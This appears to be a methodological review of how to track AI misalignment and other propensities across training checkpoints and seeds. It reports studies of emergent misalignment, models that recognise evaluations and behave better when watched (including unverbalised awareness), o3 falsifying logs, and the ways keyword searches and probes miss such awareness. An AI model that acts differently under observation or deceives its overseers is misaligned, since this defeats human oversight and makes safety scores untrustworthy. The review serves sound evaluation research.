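Separating trend from noise matters for any fixed threshold, because a noisy series tends to cross it before the trend does. Suppose a model's underlying rate stays at 4% for 13 checkpoints, with total noise of 1.5 points. Each score then has about a 9% chance of exceeding a 6% threshold, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. The internal monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues gave a warning at or before the first dangerous checkpoint in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. Some of those first crossings may have been noise, which would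 make their exact timing less meaningful than the monitor's low overall error rates (it missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones).

Evaluators would also have to adapt the formula from *Signal and Noise*, which divides the standard deviation by the average score. This works for accuracies, but it would make a behaviour that occurs 0.5% of the time look extremely noisy because the average is close to zero. Reporting the standard deviation in percentage points, without dividing it by the average, avoids the problem.

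### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examines when a propensity changes within a run. The study covers GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, a second copy on secure code. It used two seeds for nearly all the models.

The researchers measured alignment by giving each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and collecting three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. A model counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than its twin's. The twin served as a matched control, like Kaplan's.

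Of the 12 open models, two (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) became misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed, and six with neither. The remaining model has no result for the second seed. Larger models tended to shift more, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o, but the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models.

For each misaligned run, the study looked for the last checkpoint that was still "safe" and recorded how much of the coding task the model had learned by then, as a share of the total change over the run.

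| Model | Seed | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. The study concludes that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has mastered the task, and that stopping early can prevent it.

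"Safe" here, however, means only that the difference between the twins was not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05), which may be because the test was too small. The study worked backwards from the final checkpoint and stopped at the first one that met this definition. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 had a final gap of 1.34 points but did not count as misaligned, because the p-value was 0.205. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points, because its scores were less variable. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base implies a 90% interval from about −0.4 to 3.1 points, so its true gap could have been three times as large as Qwen's.

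The backward search adds another bias, which is that it can report a step later than the true onset of misalignment. Suppose the test detects misalignment 80% of the time at any one checkpoint where it is present. If five such checkpoints precede the final one, there is about a 67% chance that at least one will miss significance and that the search will stop there. A weaker test would make this bias worse, and so make early stopping look easier. With an equivalence bound, a weaker test would not have that effect.

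How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply and ended at 3.06 points. A change that large would probably have been noticed quickly, so it is fairly certain that the task came before misalignment in that run. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the last safe step was 36 of 40, so the finding depends on the last four steps, where a lasting drift and one unusually bad checkpoint would look the same. The study compared twins in 23 combinations of model and seed, and correcting for that many comparisons reduces the number of misaligned runs from seven to six. The two models that were misaligned with both seeds remain so after the correction.

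The same caution applies to the three models that became misaligned with only one seed. One seed's result can be significant and the other's not, even when the two results don't differ significantly from each other. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the significance cut-off with seed 100 (p = 0.051). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two gaps were 1.34 and 2.29 points, close enough for noise to explain the difference.

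### The same pattern in other training and other dispositions

Misalignment can appear before a model has learned its task. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of their progress on the task. No checkpoint had both learned at least 90% of the task and tested as "safe". According to the study, bad medical advice overlaps with what the alignment test covers, such as harm to people, so a model cannot learn to give it without becoming misaligned.

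Different dispositions also changed differently in the same runs. The study also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA. After training on insecure code, truthfulness fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, compared with 7 for the alignment test. Both fell in only 5 of the 15 combinations where either did. Truthfulness also tracked progress on the coding task more closely, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.07 for alignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the last safe step was 3 for truthfulness and 36 for alignment, so a developer monitoring only alignment would have missed the earlier change.

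Continued training can also undo a safeguard that seemed to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by penalising changes in selected internal features of the model. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned when training continued for several passes. The result fits the idea that overtraining is dangerous, and it means that a good score after one pass is weak evidence of how the model will score after three or four.

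### Does an early reading predict a later one?

A single run provides only one early score and one late score, so it can't show whether early scores generally predict late ones. An evaluator needs to correlate early and late scores across many runs or models. Noise limits that correlation. If both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.64, their expected correlation is at most 0.64, even if the true order of the models never changes. A weak correlation may therefore reflect an unreliable test. With these reliabilities, correcting for noise would raise an observed correlation of 0.5 to about 0.78.

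For capabilities, the ranking of models partway through training partly predicts their final ranking. Heineman and colleagues found that a moving average over recent checkpoints predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint did at almost every stage. They did not test propensities, and the runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggest that early rankings predict those less well. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 was barely distinguishable from its twin, but it ended up more misaligned than any other open model.

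Internal measurements might give earlier warning than behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, identified an internal feature that is active when a model processes speech by morally questionable characters. The feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was 0%. With a larger share of bad examples, the score rose as well. The study compared models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the feature changes before the behaviour does within one run. Nghiem and colleagues provide more direct evidence on timing, though "at or before" includes warnings that came no earlier than the behaviour.

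Later training can also undo a change quickly. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. Drift that looks lasting within one stage of training may therefore disappear in the next. The team cautions that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

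### Whether early alignment training survives

The longest interval between early and late measurements is from pretraining to the finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. About 1% of one model's text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, while another model received documents about AI systems that misbehave. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

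Before post-training, the standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the positive documents 9% of the time. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%. The team describes the effects as dampened but persistent.

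However, the early scores did not predict every later result. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI scored worse than the standard model before post-training, at 51%, but better afterward. The team suggests that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The reversal could also be partly due to the random seed, since each condition was run only once and the error bars cover only different wordings of the prompt.

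OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, reports a weaker result with documents from the same collection. The company added them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the models to reason. One model received documents about well-behaved AI, another received documents about misbehaving AI, and a third received neither. On the scenario questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most of the chat tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

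| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, spread through pretraining and midtraining | About 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with some safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
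| Tests | Scenario questions with two options | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |
| Effect after later training | Large | Small on the questions, mostly absent elsewhere |

The smaller and later dose is probably not the main reason for the difference. Tice and colleagues also added about 500 million tokens of positive documents in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A much larger model might need a larger dose, though, and OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

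The choice of tests explains more of the apparent conflict. Both teams found that some of the effect survived on the one type of test they shared. OpenAI's models also scored much higher on those questions overall, which limited how large a gap could appear. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents, and Tice and colleagues ran no chat or agent tests, where it could have faded. If the documents never influenced behaviour in those settings, reasoning training could not have erased an effect there.

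Reasoning training may still have contributed. Alignment scores improved during reinforcement learning on all but one of OpenAI's chat tests, even though the training included no safety examples, and these changes were larger than the effect of the documents. An experiment that used the same models and tests and varied only the later training would settle the question.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came close to following a disposition across checkpoints, using an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained models on documents describing dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, then fine-tuned them on examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning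 examples (164 of 8,192) to favour the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

The method of later training also mattered. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model could reason first, reinforcement learning reduced the effect only slightly. Most of these results come from a single seed and a simplified training process. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which similar documents, written around a constitution for the model, had effects that persisted through reinforcement learning.

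These results suggest that an early disposition survives best when later training does not encourage different behaviour. The experiment by Tice and colleagues fits this explanation, because its post-training safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and misuse rather than the deception and power-seeking in its test. OpenAI's results fit less well, because training on mathematics and code changed scores on tests that have little to do with either. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents about AI alignment make models better at recognising tests, in which case the scores could change while the underlying disposition stays the same.

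Asking a model about its values may not reveal the change. In the ship experiment, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew the charter's rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who tracked this disposition with interview questions would have seen little change even though the model's choices had reversed.

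## Checking that the test measures the same thing at every checkpoint

Comparing scores across checkpoints makes sense only if the test measures the same disposition at each one. Suppose the misalignment rate the developer measures falls from 10% to 8% late in a run. Training may have improved the model, but the rate would fall by the same amount if the model had learned to recognise a fifth of the prompts as tests, behaved perfectly on those, and behaved as before on the rest. In that case, using more prompts and samples would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

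### The formal condition and its grades

Psychologists call the property that fails in the second case measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the standard definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the scores on the prompts, ξ for the underlying disposition, y for a particular level of it, g for the group (here, the checkpoint), and F for the distribution of scores. At a given level of the disposition, the scores must have the same distribution at every checkpoint.

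Nobody observes ξ directly, so psychologists model each item of a test separately:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The intercept α_i is the score on prompt i when ξ is zero. The loading λ_i is how strongly that score depends on the disposition, and ε_i is noise. For yes-or-no labels, the equation works better on the log-odds scale. Psychologists then check for three grades of invariance, called configural, metric and scalar.

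| Grade | What must match | Example of a failure between checkpoints | What the developer can compare if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which prompts reflect which disposition | Early on, a deception prompt mainly shows whether the model can follow instructions | Only which prompts belong together |
| Same loadings as well | How strongly each prompt responds to the disposition | A prompt stops responding because the model now refuses it every time | How much a threat raises the rate at each checkpoint |
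| Same intercepts as well | The score each prompt gives at a given level of the disposition | The model recognises some prompts as tests | Average rates |

Showing drift means comparing average rates, which requires the third grade. The second grade is enough to compare a threat's effect across checkpoints, because the intercept cancels when the developer subtracts the rate without the threat from the rate with it. Meredith's full condition is stricter than all three grades because it also requires the noise to match.

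Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators can't assume invariance between models. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its score without making it more intelligent in general. The same problem arises between checkpoints of a single run whenever a training stage resembles some test prompts more than others.

### When the prompts change but the total does not

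A prompt shows differential item functioning if two checkpoints with the same underlying disposition show the measured behavior at different rates on it. These differences can cancel out in the total across prompts. Suppose a deception test has two prompts, and the developer collects 400 answers to each prompt at each checkpoint.

| Prompt | Deceptive answers, earlier checkpoint | Deceptive answers, later checkpoint |
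|---|---|---|
| A: report a failed experiment to a manager | 10% | 18% |
| B: answer a survey from an AI safety board | 10% | 2% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

The average hasn't changed, but the scores on A and B have changed by 3.3 and 4.8 standard errors, too much to be sampling noise. The model may have become more deceptive and now recognise B as a test, in which case B would measure test recognition more than deception. Or the model may have become more honest, while the score on A now also counts careless summaries that the judge mistakes for lies.

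The developer can't tell which explanation is right from two prompts alone. They need anchors, which are prompts they have good reason to believe work the same way at both checkpoints. If the rate on a set of anchors rose from 10% to 17%, in line with prompt A, then prompt B would be the one that had changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors this way to compare translated versions of a benchmark without assuming that models are equally able in every language.

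### Evaluation awareness over a training run

Evaluation awareness is the main threat to invariance because it can grow steadily during training, and its effect on the scores then looks like drift. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a forum post, tracked it through the training of an open 32-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, the model answered 444 harmful requests eight times each, and a judge checked whether its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Over ten checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, the share of answers that voiced this awareness rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average. On Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks, the share started lowest and rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

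The rise was uneven, but the ups and downs largely coincided across the benchmarks. Sampling noise would not produce this pattern, because each benchmark has its own prompts. The post suggests that the cause is a shared tendency to suspect a test, in which case the ups and downs are checkpoint noise in that tendency. A fault that affected all of a checkpoint's answers could have the same effect.

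Earlier stages had larger effects. Supervised fine-tuning raised voiced awareness substantially, probably because 21% of the fine-tuning answers to safety prompts mentioned a possible test. Preference training then sharply reduced it, which is harder to explain. The post points out that only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test. But just 1.6% of the rejected answers did, and preference training teaches a model the difference between the two, so this stage should have increased voiced awareness. Only one checkpoint from preference training is public.

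A second study of the same model family, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), did not find the fall at that size. It collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The table shows the share of answers with any sign of awareness.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final reasoning model |
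|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous, and the researchers had told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. The forum post used harmful requests and a different judge. In both sources, awareness in the 32B model rose after supervised fine-tuning and again in the last stage, but the effect of preference training apparently depends on the prompts or the judge.

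The rise was much steeper in a training run behind OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, reports that the share of answers voicing awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. This happened during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training, and OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests. On capability tests, the share of answers voicing suspicion of an alignment test stayed at zero. Capability scores could therefore be more comparable across the same two checkpoints than propensity scores.

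Awareness can inflate measured safety. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that answers voicing awareness refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than other answers. The effect on the total depends on how common such answers are:

inflation of the refusal rate = share of answers voicing awareness × difference in refusal rate

In their data, about 3 to 6% of answers voiced awareness, which inflated the refusal rate by at most about 1 point (6% of 18 points). If that share rose from 2% to 20.6%, as in the o3 run, and the 18-point difference stayed the same, the refusal rate would rise by 3.3 points with no other change in the model. That is as large as many differences a developer would want to interpret.

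The formula can overstate the problem, since prompts that look like tests may also be ones the model would refuse anyway. The Olmo post therefore compared answers to the same Fortress question with and without voiced awareness. The model refused somewhat more often when it voiced awareness, and this difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though the data were noisy. The formula can also understate the problem, because it leaves out awareness that the model never voices.

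### Voiced awareness and changed behaviour

A model can mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had the option to give an AI safety board false copies of its survey answers. It reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The awareness may have had no effect, or it may have held the behaviour back while the disposition grew worse, so that the two effects cancelled out.

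Editing a model's reasoning can test more directly whether awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reports that in tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, removing this awareness from the reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding it made misbehaviour less common.

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* found much smaller effects with the same approach. It covered eight open-weight models and four benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, with 500 items each. Adding a sentence about being tested changed almost nothing when it was inserted a third of the way through the reasoning. Inserting it at the very start had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 points towards a noncommittal position. Removing such sentences had small effects. The post infers that models settle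 on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The open-weight models rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers, so awareness had little room to improve them. The averages also hide opposite movements: one model's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left while others became noncommittal. An evaluator can't assume either result holds for a new model.

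According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if real consequences seem absent. Test awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer, and a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

Models can also get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

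A model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test even when its reasoning never mentions one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in code written for tests. They then suppressed every detected mention of testing in the reasoning. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to behave differently in tests, the results show that hidden awareness is possible but don't show how common it is.

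OpenAI faces the same uncertainty with o3. In a test of whether the model falsifies logs, the share of answers with reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% late in the capability run to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model became honest or stopped voicing what it recognised. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one of its audits from transcripts where the model didn't voice such awareness, but says this precaution is far from enough.

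The measure of awareness also needs to measure the same thing at every checkpoint. During the o3 run, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean oversight from outside the scenario, and OpenAI's researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. A keyword search that worked at an early checkpoint would have missed many cases later.

Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, are not yet a reliable substitute for reading the transcripts. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six models. At the best layer, every probe could tell test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but the prompt-by-prompt correlation between the probe's reading and voiced awareness stayed below 0.19. This low correlation is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because when only 6% of answers show any awareness, even a perfect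 match gives a rank correlation of only about 0.41. However, in four of the six models, random directions in the activations did at least as well as the probes.

### Formats, floors and replaced judges

Invariance can also fail for a much simpler reason: an early checkpoint may not be able to follow the answer format. In the Olmo post, the share of answers that completed the required reasoning format rose from 0% to 68% over pretraining. Suppose 10% of a model's readable answers are misaligned throughout, while the readable share rises from 30% to 90%. If the developer counts unreadable answers as harmless, the misalignment rate appears to triple from 3% to 9%. Dropping the unreadable answers gives the correct 10% in this example, but it doesn't fix cases where a model tends to lose the format on the hardest prompts. The developer should therefore report the unreadable share next to the misalignment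 rate.

Scores near 0% or 100% also hide changes, as in Kaplan's comparison with reasoning on and off. A prompt that every checkpoint has refused so far doesn't show which checkpoint is safer, though it may distinguish between later ones.

Replacing the judge partway through a run can make a model appear to drift when it hasn't changed. Larsen's two judges differed by 2.7 points on the same answers, so switching from the stricter definition of compliance to the looser one between checkpoints would have made the model appear that much worse.

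### Questionnaires that are reliable but not valid

Research on personality questionnaires gives the clearest evidence that a stable score can measure the wrong thing. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about behaviours that matter in language models, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The scores were stable across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

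Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample for the same traits. The models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain a figure this low, because it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Only verbosity showed much agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

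In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores held up fairly well under small changes of wording, but models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more of that bias in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters or recommending neighbourhoods. Choosing the checkpoint with the best questionnaire score could therefore mean choosing a more biased one.

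So what do the stable scores measure? Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that it is mostly response bias, a habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the question. They separate the two by comparing questions that point in opposite directions. On a scale from 1 to 5 with midpoint 3:

trait = 3 + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

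bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − 3

A model that answers 4 both to "I worry about things" and to "I keep my cool" gets a trait score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire had only statements like the first, the model would look anxious every time.

Across 56 models, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models on five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Because the bias was stable within each model, it made the questionnaires appear more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales where nearly all the questions were scored in the same direction, but on balanced scales the answers were barely consistent with one another.

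These percentages depend partly on how much the models really differ. If developers have trained them all towards the same agreeable character, even a modest bias will account for most of the variation. The bias was smaller in the ten commercial models than in the open ones, though still larger than in the average human profile. The finding also matters for propensity tests, because it held for behavioural tasks with labelled options. If a test always lists the misaligned action as option B, its results can't be used to separate misalignment from a preference for B.

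Human questionnaires may not have the same structure in models as in people, in which case they fail even the weakest grade of invariance. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 of them to 50 models, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. The paper links that dimension to how far a model attributes conscious experience to itself, which is an odd thing for human personality and attitude scales to measure.

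The most developed reply is that researchers have been asking the wrong questions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that models' trait profiles did not predict their choices. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad traits also predict specific behaviour poorly in people. They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour in the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. Within one conversation, these answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for people. The correlation for broad personality traits was at most 0.07.

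But a model that can see its earlier answers may act consistently with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. A developer who wants to replace a behavioural test with a questionnaire needs the result from separate conversations, because users won't begin by asking the model about its intentions.

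The correlation of 0.40 also describes how one model's answers and behaviour vary together across temperatures, seeds and system prompts, so it doesn't show that the questions would rank different models or checkpoints correctly. Contreras tested that with questions written for language models, and they mostly failed. Asking about a specific behaviour therefore seems to help more than writing the questions for language models, but either way the behaviour itself still has to be measured.

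### Checks a developer can run

The first check is to keep a set of anchor prompts in every test. Choosing them is partly circular, since the developer must know which prompts are stable to find out what has changed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) picked anchors for a multilingual safety test with one statistical method and checked them with two others. The rankings agreed only weakly (correlations of 0.36 and 0.24), although the anchors did show less differential functioning than the other prompts. It is safer to choose anchors before seeing the results, prefer those that resemble real use, and repeat the analysis without half of them.

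The developer should also compare checkpoints prompt by prompt, but this takes more answers than comparing averages. With five answers per prompt, even a change from no bad answers to five out of five has a p-value of about 0.008. In a test of 200 prompts, a change on a single prompt needs a p-value below about 0.00025 to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 30% bad answers on one prompt at that threshold would take about 150 answers at each checkpoint. Comparing groups of prompts, such as those that mention AI safety and those that don't, takes far fewer answers per prompt.

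Comparing checkpoints is more informative if the developer gives each one two versions of every task, the usual version and a realistic version with the signs of a test removed. Suppose the misalignment rate is 10% on both versions early in the run, and later 4% on the usual version and 10% on the realistic one. The apparent improvement then probably comes from the model recognising the test.

Making a scenario convincing takes more than adding detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing system prompt instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. Hobbhahn adds that a scenario sometimes has to match a model's mistaken beliefs, such as its idea of the current date. A variant that fools an early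 checkpoint may not fool a later one, so the developer also has to measure awareness on the variants, both by reading the model's reasoning and by asking it afterwards.

One fixed judge should label the stored answers from every checkpoint together, in random order and with no sign of which checkpoint each one came from. An open-weight judge is useful because no provider can change or withdraw it during the run. If a new judge is unavoidable, it should relabel the old answers too.

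### Invariance tests that need more models

A developer with a few checkpoints can't use most of the formal tests from psychology. The standard one, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, estimates the loadings separately in each group and tests whether they are equal. It requires many subjects per group, and a checkpoint counts as one subject however many answers it gives.

Even 25 models in each group would not be enough for a useful test. If a prompt's correlation with the disposition were 0.5 in the first group, it would have to fall to about −0.3 in the second for the comparison to detect the change 80% of the time. Contreras had 25 models in total and 240 questions in the factor analysis. The confirmatory factor models fitted poorly, so the study relied on whether the same factors reappeared in separate halves of the data. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis and Cronbach's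 alpha because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but Sühr and colleagues note that many derive from a few pretrained models and are far from independent.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, a classic check for differential item functioning, compares subjects from two groups who have the same total score. Two checkpoints provide only two totals, which may not match. Even in the multilingual safety study, which had more data, about 32% of prompt-language combinations gave no result because too few subjects shared a score.

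An evaluator can create a larger sample by giving each checkpoint many system prompts or personas. The loadings then describe how one checkpoint's answers vary with its instructions rather than how models differ, and they may depend on the personas chosen. With only two checkpoints and no personas, the evaluator can still test whether the log-odds shift by the same amount on every test prompt. If the shifts are uneven, either some test prompts are more sensitive to the disposition than others or some have changed meaning, and the evaluator can't tell which from the total scores alone.

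## Repeating the training run with a new seed

A developer can test one model thoroughly and still know very little about what a second training run with the same recipe would produce. Suppose a recipe yields models whose true misalignment rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training runs. Testing one of these models on 200 randomly drawn prompts adds sampling noise of about 1.5 points, so its score typically lies √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points from the recipe's average. With 20,000 prompts, the sampling noise falls to 0.15 points, but the score still typically lies 2.0 points from that average. A 95% interval that accounts only for sampling noise would be about ±0.3 points, and it would miss the recipe's average nearly nine times in ten.

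A single run can't show the size of this error either, because estimating the spread between runs takes at least two. Even five runs give only a rough estimate. If rates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated one.

For a claim about a training recipe, the unit of analysis is therefore the run, so each run counts as one independent observation. Treating 20,000 answers from one run as 20,000 observations of the recipe is the same error, one level up, as treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants.

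### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of the data. They used DataDecide, a public collection of small models that covers 25 data recipes, each with its own sources and filtering of the pretraining text. For each recipe, it has three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining seed. The team made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its answers that were not refusals.

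The team then correlated these failure rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models. Even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. The correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without that noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

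Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates. To estimate each one, the team correlated the rates from the model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then used the Spearman–Brown formula to get the value for all 20 answers. For example, a correlation of 0.90 between the halves gives a reliability of 2 × 0.90 / 1.90, or about 0.95.

For the twelve models built on one of the recipes, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Pairs of models from different pretraining runs correlated at 0.767, which becomes 0.767/0.945, or 0.81, when corrected for reliability. Pairs from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.930, or 0.98 after the same correction.

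The team also checked the correction by repeating the safety training of these twelve models with the same seeds and a slightly different computing set-up, which should have changed almost nothing. The observed correlation between each model and its copy was 0.945, no higher than the reliability, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

The correction only handles noise that is independent between the two models. Two models from one pretraining run often write nearly the same answer. If the judge mislabels both, the measured correlation is too high, and the correction raises it further.

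Across all 25 recipes, the results were as follows.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt failing at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only a further 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The team had preregistered the opposite prediction, that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

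The team could identify a model's pretraining run from its pattern of failures, even after safety training with a new seed. They picked the right run out of all 75 every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the data recipe was much harder, and they matched only 24 of 50 models correctly with all the prompts.

Pretraining data might well have mattered more if the 25 recipes had differed more. They are fairly similar, and several are mixtures or filtered versions of the same sources. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, and its models correlated at 0.647 with those from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own runs.

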